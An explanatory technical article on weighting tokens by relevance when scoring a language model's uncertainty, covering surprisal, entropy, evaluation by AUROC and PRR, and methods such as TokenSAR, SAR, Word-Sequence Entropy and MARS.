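# Weighting tokens by relevance when scoring a language model's uncertainty

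## From token probabilities to one uncertainty score

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Generating an answer therefore also produces a probability for each token in it. Uncertainty quantification turns information of this kind into a number that indicates how much to trust the answer. Software can then withhold a doubtful answer, send it to a person or look the matter up. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists more than thirty ways to produce such a number. Some use token probabilities, while others compare several answers to the same question, inspect the model's internal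 activations or ask the model to grade itself.

The scores that need the least compute use only the token probabilities of a single answer, and the usual one counts every token equally. This is odd when only some of the tokens answer the question. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked which planet is known as the Red Planet and replies "Mars is known as the Red Planet." "Mars" answers the question, and the other words are there for grammar and a natural tone. Such words are filler, meaning tokens that could change without changing the answer.

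Since 2023, several groups have proposed weighting tokens by relevance. Their methods start from the same few formulas and differ mainly in how they measure relevance. TokenSAR deletes a token and measures the change in meaning. MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring) deletes a phrase and checks whether the answer still holds. CSL (Contextualized Sequence Likelihood) takes its weights from the model's own attention. Focus uses word type and rarity, and LARS (Learnable Response Scoring) trains a network on labelled answers.

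### Surprisal and length

Write pᵢ for the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of an answer, given the question and the tokens already written. The probability of the whole answer y to a question x is the product over its L tokens:

P(y | x) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

Long products of small numbers are awkward, so most methods work with the surprisal of each token:

sᵢ = −ln pᵢ

Surprisal is 0 for a token of probability 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for a probability of 0.001. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its token surprisals sum to −ln P(y | x).

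That total grows with length even when every token is an easy one. Four tokens of probability 0.9 make an answer of probability 0.66; twenty of them make an answer of probability 0.12. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, a study of machine translation and speech recognition, therefore divide by the length. The result is the length-normalized score, or mean surprisal:

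s̄ = (1/L) Σ sᵢ

Perplexity, which many papers report instead, is e raised to the power s̄ and puts answers in exactly the same order.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) remark in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the convention of dividing by length has little theoretical justification and amounts to assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. For trivia questions, where the reference answer is a word or two, a long reply may well be less certain, in which case the division discards useful information.

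### Entropy over several answers

A score for one answer ignores everything else the model might have written. Entropy brings the alternatives in. It is the expected surprisal of an answer drawn from the model, with the sum running over all possible answers:

H(x) = −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x)

No computer can run through all possible answers, so Malinin and Gales estimate the entropy from K sampled answers. In the simplest version the estimate is just the mean of their length-normalized scores:

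H(x) ≈ (1/K) Σ s̄(yₖ)

"Predictive entropy" usually refers to an average of this kind, but *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which introduced TokenSAR, also uses the term for the total surprisal of a single answer.

Entropy has a weakness when many wordings share one meaning. Suppose, as Kuhn and colleagues do, that a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, exactly what it would be if the second answer were "Rome". Their remedy is semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring the spread. A small model trained to recognise logical implication compares the answers in pairs, and two answers share a group when each implies the other in the context of the question. The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities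 of its members, and

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

This comes to 0.33 in the Paris case. When Kuhn and colleagues, and later Bakman and colleagues, estimate the quantity from samples, they take a plain average of −ln P(c | x) over the groups found. That average is 1.20 for the three Paris answers. The two formulas give different results because the plain average gives a rare meaning the same weight as a common one.

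Grouping partly addresses the filler problem, since answers that differ only in filler go in the same group. Kuhn and colleagues expected this to help but did not test it, and they acknowledge that it is only a partial fix. Each sampled answer's probability is still the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so unlikely phrasing still lowers the probability of its group.

### How researchers grade a score

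Uncertainty scores come on different scales, so researchers mostly judge them by the order in which they put answers. The commonest measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a graph, but the number has a plain reading. Mark each answer in a test set right or wrong; AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a lower uncertainty than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

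AUROC = Pr(U_correct < U_wrong) + ½ Pr(U_correct = U_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary length-normalized entropy across 30 pairings of tasks with models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families.

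Those pairs of answers normally come from different questions, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that a score can help choose among answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an easy question and a hard one, each with ten answers. Nine answers to the easy question and one answer to the hard question are right. A certainty score assigns 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one. Its AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5, no better than chance, within each question.

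AUROC also requires each output to be marked right or wrong, which is hard to do for a translation or a summary. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, criticize papers for choosing the cut-off quite arbitrarily. Marking errors also distort AUROC. According to a formula in Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, flipping a random tenth of the marks lowers the measured AUROC from 0.80 to 0.74.

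The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, accepts graded marks. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) sets out the procedure: sort the answers by uncertainty, discard a growing share from the uncertain end, and record the mean quality of what is left at each step. The area under that curve then goes on a scale between two reference points, random discarding and an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

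PRR = (area for the score − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

Zero means no better than random, 1 matches the oracle, and a negative value means that discarding by this score does harm.

To compare AUROC and PRR, take four answers that are, from least to most uncertain, right, wrong, right and wrong. In three of the four right–wrong pairs, the right answer is less uncertain, so AUROC is 0.75. Starting with all four answers and discarding the most uncertain one each time gives mean qualities of 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1. The oracle order would give 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 1, and random discarding stays at 0.5 on average. Taking the mean of the four points as the area, PRR is 0.57.

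If rejection stops once half the answers are gone, the same ranking gets a PRR of only 0.25. *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on when a small model should defer to a large one, for example, computes PRR only up to 50% rejection, to keep extreme rejection from inflating the figure. PRR values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the range of rejection is the same. AUROC and PRR can also rank methods differently. When Kang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.799 and a PRR of 0.652. Eccentricity, which measures how widely sampled answers scatter in meaning, had a higher AUROC (0.809) but a lower PRR (0.645).

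Dividing by length can raise or lower PRR, depending on how long the outputs are. Vashurin and colleagues sorted outputs from Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B by length. For outputs of 86 to 138 characters, the whole-answer probability without length division had a PRR of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for perplexity. For outputs of 7 to 24 characters, perplexity had the higher PRR, 0.71 compared with 0.67. A relevance-weighted score that beats the length-normalized score may therefore still not beat the best unweighted score based on token probabilities.

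### The weighted score, and how far it can move

The general weighted score replaces the equal shares of 1/L with a relevance weight wᵢ for each token:

U = Σ wᵢ sᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Papers often write the score as a product of token probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. This product equals e to the power −U, so the two forms carry the same information. Weighting combines easily with the entropies above because the product can replace the length-normalized probability. Bakman and colleagues make this substitution throughout, including inside semantic entropy, so relevance weights can help score a single answer or a whole sample of answers.

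How much can the weights change? Subtract the mean surprisal from the weighted score:

U − s̄ = Σ wᵢ sᵢ − (1/L) Σ sᵢ = Σ (wᵢ − 1/L) sᵢ

Both the weights and the equal shares sum to 1, so the differences wᵢ − 1/L sum to zero. Taking the constant s̄ away from every surprisal therefore leaves the total as it was:

U − s̄ = Σ (wᵢ − 1/L)(sᵢ − s̄) = L × Cov(w, s)

The last step holds because 1/L is the mean weight, and a covariance is the mean of this product of deviations over the L tokens. The difference between U and s̄ is also the product of three factors: the correlation between weight and surprisal, the spread of the weights relative to their mean, and the spread of the surprisals. If any of these is close to zero, U stays close to s̄. A relevance judge will therefore change the score little if it gives all tokens roughly the same weight, however sensible its small distinctions are, or if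 its weights vary widely but are uncorrelated with surprisal.

If an answer has only one token, that token's weight must be 1, so no method of this form can change the answer's score. This matters in practice because the questions in popular test sets call for very short answers. Vashurin and colleagues report that reference answers average 4 tokens in CoQA, a set of conversational questions about text passages, and 4.3 in TriviaQA. A model's own replies can be longer.

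In their benchmark, the PRRs of TokenSAR and perplexity never differ by more than 0.01 across seven bands of output length, which fits the identity. Weights that are nearly equal, or unrelated to surprisal, would produce this result. But PRR depends only on the order of the scores, so the weights may instead change scores a lot, by similar amounts for good and bad answers. Such large changes require a large covariance, but weighting improves AUROC or PRR only if it raises the scores of wrong answers relative to those of right ones.

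### An invented example

This example compares two replies a model might give when asked for the capital of Australia. The probabilities and weights below are made up, and each word counts as one token.

| Reply | Token | Probability | Surprisal | Relevance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | That | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| Right | would | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Right | be | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
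| Right | Canberra | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Wrong | The | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | capital | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | is | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | Sydney | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.85 |

With equal weights, the right answer gets an uncertainty score of 0.67 and the wrong one 0.31, so the right answer is rated more uncertain. With the relevance weights, the scores are 0.22 and 0.90, which reverses the order and raises AUROC on this one pair from 0 to 1.

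Filler raises the Canberra reply's score because "That" is an unusual first word, and its surprisal makes up most of the total. Filler lowers the Sydney reply's score because three predictable words dilute the surprisal of the one uncertain word. The covariance has opposite signs in the two cases, and weighting lowers the Canberra score by 0.45 and raises the Sydney score by 0.59.

The weights and probabilities in this example both favor relevance weighting. The weights come from someone who already knew which word gave the answer, but a real relevance judge has to find that word. If the model had given "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, every token in the wrong reply would have had a low surprisal. U is an average, so it can't exceed the largest surprisal in the answer, and no choice of weights can expose an error when the model gave every token a high probability. Relevance weighting can also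 overstate uncertainty. If a model splits its probability between "Britain" and "UK", the word it writes has a high surprisal only because of the wording, and a relevance weight increases that surprisal's effect on the score.

### Where the uncertainty sits in real answers

Duan and colleagues measured whether real answers look like this, and their measurement gave the field its motivation. In their example, the question is what the ratio of an object's mass to its volume is, and the reply is "density of an object". The word "density" answers the question, but "of" can account for an extremely large share of the uncertainty. To see how general the pattern is, they sampled ten answers to each CoQA question from OPT-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters.

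Duan and colleagues then computed two numbers for each token. The first was its relevance, which they judged by deleting the token and seeing how much the meaning of the text changed. The second was its share of the uncertainty, which is its surprisal divided by the total surprisal of the answer. Most tokens had low relevance. When they sorted the tokens by relevance into ten bins of equal width and added up the uncertainty shares in each bin, the low-relevance tokens together accounted for most of the uncertainty.

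Duan and colleagues deliberately sum uncertainty rather than average it, arguing that irrelevant tokens are so numerous that a per-token average might hide their real effect. The sums fairly describe where the total comes from, but they partly reflect how many tokens each bin contains. If 80% of the tokens in each answer were irrelevant and every token had the same surprisal, the irrelevant tokens would supply 80% of the uncertainty and the chart would look just as lopsided. Yet by the covariance identity, no set of weights could change any score. The effect of weighting depends on whether relevant and irrelevant tokens within the same answer differ in surprisal, and sums over bins do not isolate that difference.

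Newer models' certainty also differs systematically between kinds of token, though not always in the direction that the "of" example suggests. Zhou and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, GPT-OSS-20B and two Gemma 4 models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Under all four of their measures, the models were more certain on average about punctuation, formatting, mathematical symbols and digits than about word-like tokens. An answer's average therefore depends partly on its mix of token types. Such filler dilutes a score, as the easy words before "Sydney" do. The study grouped function words with content words as word-like tokens, so it does not settle whether "of" is typically harder to predict than "density".

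The CoQA measurement shows an imbalance, but it does not show that correcting the imbalance predicts errors better, because it does not compare right answers with wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple correction of their own. They dropped every token after the first in each word, since the later tokens are easier to predict, and averaged certainty over the rest. Whether this improved or worsened the ranking depended on the model, the dataset and whether the comparison was between questions or between answers to one question.

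## Deleting a token and measuring the change in meaning

Duan and colleagues designed TokenSAR as half of a larger method, SAR. The other half, SentSAR, compares whole sampled answers with one another. The paper's main results are for SAR, so only its separate results for TokenSAR show how much the token weights help.

### How TokenSAR computes a score

Duan and colleagues judge relevance with a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and returns one number for how similar they are. Theirs is built on RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters. According to its documentation page, Hugging Face's *Cross-Encoder for Semantic Textual Similarity*, the cross-encoder was trained on the STS benchmark, a collection of English sentence pairs with similarity ratings, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

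To score an answer y to a question x, TokenSAR goes through these steps:

1. Join the question and the answer into one text.
2. Delete the i-th token of the answer and leave everything else, including the question, in place.
3. Give both texts to the cross-encoder, which returns their similarity gᵢ.
4. Take rᵢ = 1 − |gᵢ| as the token's raw relevance.
5. Once every token has had its turn, divide by the sum: wᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rⱼ.
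6. Multiply each weight by the token's surprisal and add: TokenSAR = Σ wᵢ sᵢ.

Duan and colleagues say the division in step 5 makes tokens comparable across answers and removes the advantage that short answers have in a plain sum. If every deletion changed the meaning by the same amount, all the weights would be 1/L and TokenSAR would equal the mean surprisal.

The paper's example, "density of an object" as the reply to a question about mass and volume, shows the arithmetic. The similarities and surprisals below are invented.

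| Deleted token | Similarity | 1 − similarity | Weight | Surprisal | Weight × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.240 |
| of | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.40 | 0.096 |
| an | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| object | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.014 |

The mean surprisal is 0.75, and "of" accounts for 80% of it. TokenSAR is 0.35, and "density" accounts for about two thirds of it. Joining the question to both texts helps here because "object" also appears in the question, so deleting it from the answer loses little meaning.

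The weights depend only on the relative sizes of the changes caused by each deletion. If the question were much longer and every deletion changed the joined text a tenth as much, the third column would read 0.040, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.007, and the weights would stay the same. But the similarity model would then have to measure very small differences accurately. An error of 0.002 would double the unnormalized weight of "of". The weights also sum to 1 whatever the answer contains, so even a reply such as "I am not sure about that" gets a full set of relevance weights, although none of its tokens answers the question.

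The cross-encoder measures general similarity of meaning, not whether a text still answers the question. In a long answer, no single deletion changes the general meaning much, so the weights can be nearly equal. In Bakman and colleagues' example about the Burj Khalifa, the tokens of the name get little more weight than the words around them.

### Credit for resembling the other answers

SentSAR leaves the tokens alone and works on K sampled answers to the same question. It starts from the probability of each whole answer and adds a credit for every other answer that resembles it:

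E(yⱼ) = −ln [ P(yⱼ | x) + (1/t) Σ g(yⱼ, yₖ) P(yₖ | x) ]

The sum runs over the other answers, g is the similarity from the same cross-encoder, and t is a constant that sets the size of the credit. An answer therefore counts as less uncertain when the model also gave high probabilities to similar answers. SentSAR is the mean of E over the K answers.

In the earlier example about the capital of France, the three answers were "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Suppose the first two have a similarity of 0.9, all other pairs have 0.3, and t is 1. SentSAR is then 0.41. If the second answer is "Rome" instead, with a similarity of 0.3 to each of the others, SentSAR rises to 0.66. Without the credit, the mean surprisal is 1.30 in both cases.

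Semantic entropy is also lower when answers agree, but computing it requires a yes-or-no decision on whether two answers share a meaning. Duan and colleagues checked such decisions by hand for 120 questions with answers that averaged more than 20 tokens, and judged about 36.7% of them undesirable. SentSAR uses a graded similarity, so a doubtful pair counts as partial agreement.

In the experiments, t is 0.001, which multiplies the credit by a thousand. The answer's own probability then has little effect on the score unless the other answers are very unlikely or very different, so SentSAR measures agreement almost entirely. The exact value of t matters little. For OPT-13b on CoQA, the AUROC of the full SAR score was 0.753 with t at 0.001, 0.752 with t at 1 and 0.743 with t at 10.

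To combine TokenSAR and SentSAR, SAR computes TokenSAR for each sampled answer, converts the result back into a probability-like number, e^(−TokenSAR), and replaces each P(y | x) in SentSAR with that number.

### What the token weights add

Duan and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow instructions, and pretrained models, which have not. The instruction-tuned models were Vicuna-13b, Vicuna-33b, WizardLM-13b and LLaMA-2-13b-chat. Each answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science questions. The pretrained models were four sizes of OPT, tested on CoQA, and two sizes of LLaMA, tested on CoQA and TriviaQA. For each question, the model wrote one answer to be graded, always choosing the most likely next token. It also wrote five or ten more answers by random sampling, and the uncertainty scores were computed from these.

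Grading used Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. An answer counted as correct if its score was above a threshold. The averages below use a threshold of 0.5 for the first group and 0.3 for the second.

| Score | Instruction-tuned models, AUROC | Pretrained models, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy (total surprisal) | 0.675 | 0.643 |
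| Length-normalized entropy | 0.644 | 0.712 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.653 | 0.731 |
| TokenSAR | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| SentSAR | 0.727 | 0.696 |
| SAR | 0.724 | 0.742 |

On average, TokenSAR scores 0.003 higher than the better of the two simple entropies in each group. Among the eight pairings of an instruction-tuned model with a dataset, TokenSAR scores higher than the better simple entropy in five, ties in one and scores lower in two, with differences from −0.003 to 0.010. On CoQA, the differences for the pretrained models range from −0.001 to 0.004. On TriviaQA, they are 0.010 and 0.008 for the two LLaMA models. Duan and colleagues give no error bars, so it's unclear whether an average gain of 0.003 would appear again in a new sample of answers.

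The results can also be read more favorably. TokenSAR scores 0.034 higher than equal weighting on the instruction-tuned models, so its weights do change the ranking there. It also scores close to the better of the two simple entropies in both groups, even though that is the undivided total in the first group and the length-normalized score in the second. Someone who doesn't know in advance whether to divide by length would lose little by using TokenSAR.

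The paper's headline result is that SAR scores 7.1 AUROC points higher than semantic entropy on the instruction-tuned models. Semantic entropy did worse than plain predictive entropy in that test, and SAR's gain over predictive entropy is 4.9 points. SentSAR alone gains 5.2 points over predictive entropy, so adding the token weights lowers the average slightly. SAR beats SentSAR in only three of the eight pairings.

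On the pretrained models, SentSAR alone scores below the length-normalized entropy, and putting TokenSAR inside it raises the average from 0.696 to 0.742. This adds the token weights, but it also removes the penalty on long answers that comes with SentSAR's whole-answer probabilities. Most of the improvement probably comes from removing that penalty, since TokenSAR and the length-normalized entropy differ by only 0.003 on these models. The instruction-tuned results fit this explanation, because dividing by length hurt there and SAR came out no better than SentSAR. A fair test of relevance would compare SAR with a version of SentSAR that uses length-normalized probabilities, which Duan and colleagues do not include.

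The two columns shouldn't be compared directly, because the threshold also affects the results. For OPT-30b on CoQA at a threshold of 0.5, SAR scores 0.748 and its two components, TokenSAR and SentSAR, both score 0.723. Loosening the threshold to 0.3 raises SAR to 0.767 and TokenSAR to 0.746 but lowers SentSAR to 0.698.

### The choice of similarity model, and the cost

SAR may work only as well as the similarity model it uses. Duan and colleagues replaced the RoBERTa cross-encoder with two smaller general-purpose models, MiniLM and MPNet, and then with OPT-13b itself. Averaged over four sizes of OPT, SAR had an AUROC of 0.747 with RoBERTa, about 0.735 with either MiniLM or MPNet, and 0.729 with OPT-13b. Semantic entropy averaged 0.717 on the same models, so SAR did better with every similarity model, though OPT-13b cut its lead by more than half. Because the experiment changed the similarity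 model in both halves of SAR at once, it doesn't show how sensitive the token weights alone are to that choice.

TokenSAR runs the cross-encoder once for every token in the answer, so longer answers take more computation. Each pass processes the question and the answer twice. SAR repeats this for each sampled answer, so five answers of 20 tokens need 100 passes, plus ten comparisons between answers. Bakman and colleagues estimate that for a ten-token answer, their method, which runs a model of 110 million parameters once, needs about a thirtieth of TokenSAR's computation. The passes are independent, so a graphics processor can run many at once, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

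The timings published by Duan and colleagues don't cover token deletion, because they include neither TokenSAR nor the full SAR. The paper does acknowledge that similarity calculations may add delay in practice. For Vicuna-13b on SciQ, it reports 4.09 seconds per question to generate five answers, 1.19 seconds to compute their probabilities and 2.58 seconds for SentSAR's comparisons. SentSAR with two answers takes 2.64 seconds and beats predictive entropy with five answers, which takes 5.28 seconds. SentSAR's average AUROC is 0.708 on SciQ and 0.685 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.692 and 0.657 for predictive entropy.

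### Deleting part of a word

Many tokens are only parts of words, and deleting one leaves a fragment. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), who introduced CSL in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, object that such deletions produce non-words and badly ungrammatical sentences, which could confuse the model that compares the texts. A similarity model trained on ordinary sentences has seen few sentences like these.

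Deleting one piece of a word could give that piece too much or too little weight, depending on how the model split the word. The deletion may leave a strange fragment that makes the text look very different, which gives the deleted piece too much weight. But if the rest of a long name is still recognizable, each piece may get little weight even though the whole name is the answer.

Uneven weights within a word matter because the surprisals are also uneven. Zhou and colleagues found that the later pieces of a word are easier to predict. Suppose a model writes "Canberra" as "Can" and "berra", with surprisals of 2.0 and 0.02. If the pieces have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, the word adds 1.20 to the score. If the weights are swapped, it adds 0.41. The answer and its probabilities are the same in both cases, and the score differs only because the judge measured different changes in meaning when each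 piece was deleted.

Lin and colleagues also call the method unaware of context. This criticism fits their description of TokenSAR better than the original method. They describe comparing the answer with and without the token, but Duan and colleagues put the question before the answer in both texts. This gives the cross-encoder some context, though the input doesn't mark the second part of each text as an answer to the first.

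### TokenSAR in software

Many researchers encounter TokenSAR through LM-Polygraph, the open-source library behind the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues. Its module `lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.cross_encoder_similarity` handles the deletions. The code converts the answer's tokens to text, puts the model's input in front, and builds one version without each answer token. It then pairs the full text with each shortened version and sends the pairs to the same RoBERTa cross-encoder in batches of ten.

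Control tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, get a similarity of 1 and therefore no weight, so the model's certainty about where to stop doesn't affect the score. An answer with a single token gets a fixed similarity of 0.5, though any value below 1 would work because the division gives a lone token a weight of 1.

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.token_sar* subtracts each similarity from 1, divides each result by their total, multiplies by the tokens' surprisals and adds the products. It applies this calculation to the single answer that the model writes by always choosing the most likely token. Duan and colleagues instead estimate uncertainty from sampled answers and use it to predict whether that single answer is right. A benchmark result from LM-Polygraph therefore tests the same weights in a score that takes less computation.

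SentSAR and SAR use samples. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.sentence_sar* takes the undivided probabilities of the sampled answers and a table of their similarities. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.sar* first computes TokenSAR for every sample and converts the results to probabilities. Both files fix t at 0.001. Sampling often produces the same text several times, so the library saves work by comparing repeated answers only once.

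TokenSAR may work poorly on long inputs. RoBERTa-large reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and each comparison contains the full input twice, including any passage or worked examples. If the software cuts the excess from the end of each text, a long enough input would push the answer out of both. Every deletion would then get the same score, so the weights would be equal and TokenSAR would become the ordinary mean surprisal without any warning.

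*Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) includes TokenSAR among the token-level scores for models that take both images and text. The paper treats each weighted surprisal as a separate token score and gives the average and the maximum as example ways to combine token scores. The original method adds TokenSAR's token scores because the weights already sum to 1. Averaging them would divide by length a second time and make long answers look more certain than they are.

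### Whole words and medical questions

Medical vocabulary is hard to handle by deleting single tokens, because tokenizers split rare and compound terms into many pieces. Duan and colleagues tested the full SAR score on two sets of medical exam questions. With Vicuna-13b, it scored 0.717 on MedMCQA, compared with 0.685 for semantic entropy, but both scored about 0.60 on MedQA.

*Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) adapted the approach to medicine. Its method deletes a whole word at a time and gives every token in the word the same relevance. Besides the cross-encoder, it adds an implication model of the kind used in semantic entropy, which estimates the probability that the full text implies the shortened one. The method keeps the lower of the two similarity scores. Neither model has medical training, and Wang and colleagues worried that a model might rate every shortened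 text as highly similar to the original and so miss the keywords. Taking the lower score makes that less likely.

The paper gives less attention to a third change, which may matter as much. On four of its five datasets, the method multiplies each token's surprisal by its raw relevance and sums the products without dividing by the total relevance, so an answer with many relevant words gets a higher uncertainty than an answer with one. The method also has a sequence-level part that works like SentSAR, and it combines the two parts as SAR does.

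Wang and colleagues tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters each, including LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Mistral and Zephyr, and sampled five answers per question. They counted an answer as correct if another cross-encoder rated its similarity to the reference above 0.5. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the models.

| Dataset | Predictive entropy | TokenSAR | Word-level part | Combined score |
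|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QA | 0.697 | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.712 |
| MedQA | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.542 | 0.584 |
| MedMCQA | 0.496 | 0.507 | 0.523 | 0.554 |
| PubMedQA | 0.603 | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.653 |
| MedQuAD | 0.516 | 0.615 | 0.626 | 0.615 |

The word-level part beats TokenSAR on every dataset, by 0.023 on average. That supports using whole words, but the word-level part also adds a second judge and, except on MedQuAD, doesn't divide by length. Dropping the division could account for part of the gain on COVID-QA and PubMedQA, where predictive entropy, which also doesn't divide by length, beats TokenSAR. On MedQA and MedMCQA, predictive entropy is at chance level and behind TokenSAR, so the use of whole words or the second judge is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues did not test the three changes separately.

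On MedQuAD, which has much longer answers, the method does normalize relevance. TokenSAR and the word-level part both outperform predictive entropy by about 0.10. Length-normalized entropy is not among the baselines, so that lead may come more from normalizing for length than from weighting by relevance.

As with SAR, the sequence-level part accounts for much of the final result. The combined score averages 0.624 over the five datasets, while the word-level part alone and the full SAR both average 0.595. These averages are all low, and on the two sets of exam questions even the combined score stays below 0.59, not far above guessing.

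When Rouge-L is used to judge whether answers are correct, the word-level part averages 0.652 and TokenSAR averages 0.630. These averages are less reliable because long answers rarely share enough wording with the reference to be marked correct. Wang and colleagues had to exclude some model-dataset pairings that had no correct answers. For Vicuna on PubMedQA, the sequence-level part scored 0.35 and the word-level part scored 0.89.

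Wang and colleagues expect their method to need less computation than SAR because it deletes words instead of tokens, and an answer never has more words than tokens. But the method runs two judges on each deletion, so it saves model passes only if words average more than two tokens, which ordinary English words do not.

The score can also be used to choose answers. For each COVID-QA question, the sampled answer with the lowest uncertainty replaced the model's most likely answer. Under the similarity rule with a threshold of 0.5, choosing by the word-level part of the score raised accuracy by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the model. This gave better answers than choosing by the combined score in nearly every test, although the combined score was usually better at predicting which questions a model would get wrong.

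With Rouge-L at a threshold of 0.3, Mistral's accuracy rose from 17.8% to 62.3%. The same model gained only 4 points under the similarity rule, so most of the gain probably came from a change in the form of the answers. A weighted sum tends to be lowest for short answers, and Rouge-L tends to give higher scores to answers about as short as the reference. Wang and colleagues compared the chosen answers only with the model's most likely one. A comparison with the shortest of the five samples would also have been useful.

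## Deleting a phrase and checking whether the answer still holds

TokenSAR's similarity model compares general meaning, so a phrase can get a high weight without helping to answer the question. MARS deletes one phrase at a time and uses an answer-checking model to estimate whether the shortened text still gives the same answer.

### The answer-checking model

MARS relies on BEM (BERT matching), which Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* to grade question-answering systems. Test sets list only a few acceptable answers to each question, so exact comparison marks many good answers wrong. BEM takes the question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and estimates the probability that the candidate can replace the reference.

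Bulian and colleagues trained BEM on 9,090 human ratings. Each rating compared a reference answer from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with a different answer a model had picked from the same passage. Raters accepted the model's answer if it conveyed at least the same information as the reference and added nothing misleading or badly superfluous.

Whether a word matters depends on the question. If the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers", because the question already supplies the missing word. But if the question is about a feature of the weather in Southern California, "rain" can't replace "infrequent rain". Each replacement deletes a word, which is why a model trained on ratings of such replacements suits MARS.

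On test pairs, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM agreed with the human ratings 89.7% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a measure of word overlap with a tuned cut-off. In a separate comparison, BEM's accuracy was 90.7% with the question as input and 89.3% without it, so it gets most of its accuracy from comparing the two answers.

Later checks on BEM gave mixed results. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports that BEM was 92% accurate on a hand-labelled part of HotpotQA, compared with 22% for exact matching. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, judged the answers of twelve systems to 301 questions by hand. BEM ranked the older systems much as the human judges did. But it accepted 18 of 47 wrong answers from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following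 model, that contained claims the judges could not attribute to a source. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, found BEM unstable across styles of question-answering dataset.

BEM's weakness at spotting invented facts matters less for MARS, because the model's own answer serves as the reference. BEM only has to estimate whether "The capital is" can replace "The capital is Sydney", which doesn't depend on whether Sydney is the capital. The form of the text is a bigger concern, because BEM was trained on short spans copied from passages, while MARS gives it whole sentences, some with a phrase missing from the middle. Bulian and colleagues list the focus on short answers as a limitation.

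### From deletions to weights

For an answer of L tokens, Bakman and colleagues compute the weights as follows:

1. Split the answer into phrases with Flair, a language-processing tool that marks noun phrases, verb phrases and similar units.
2. Delete the k-th phrase and keep the rest of the answer.
3. Give BEM the question, the full answer as the reference and the shortened answer as the candidate. Call its output oₖ.
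4. Take 1 − oₖ as the importance of the phrase and divide it equally among the phrase's tokens. Call each token's part aᵢ.
5. Turn these parts into shares that sum to 1 with a softmax: uᵢ = e^(aᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(aⱼ/τ), with the temperature τ set to 0.01.
6. Mix each share with an equal weight: wᵢ = 1/(2L) + uᵢ/2.

The score is then Σ wᵢ sᵢ, as in the general formula. Working with phrases keeps "William" and "Shakespeare" together and avoids the broken words left by deleting single tokens.

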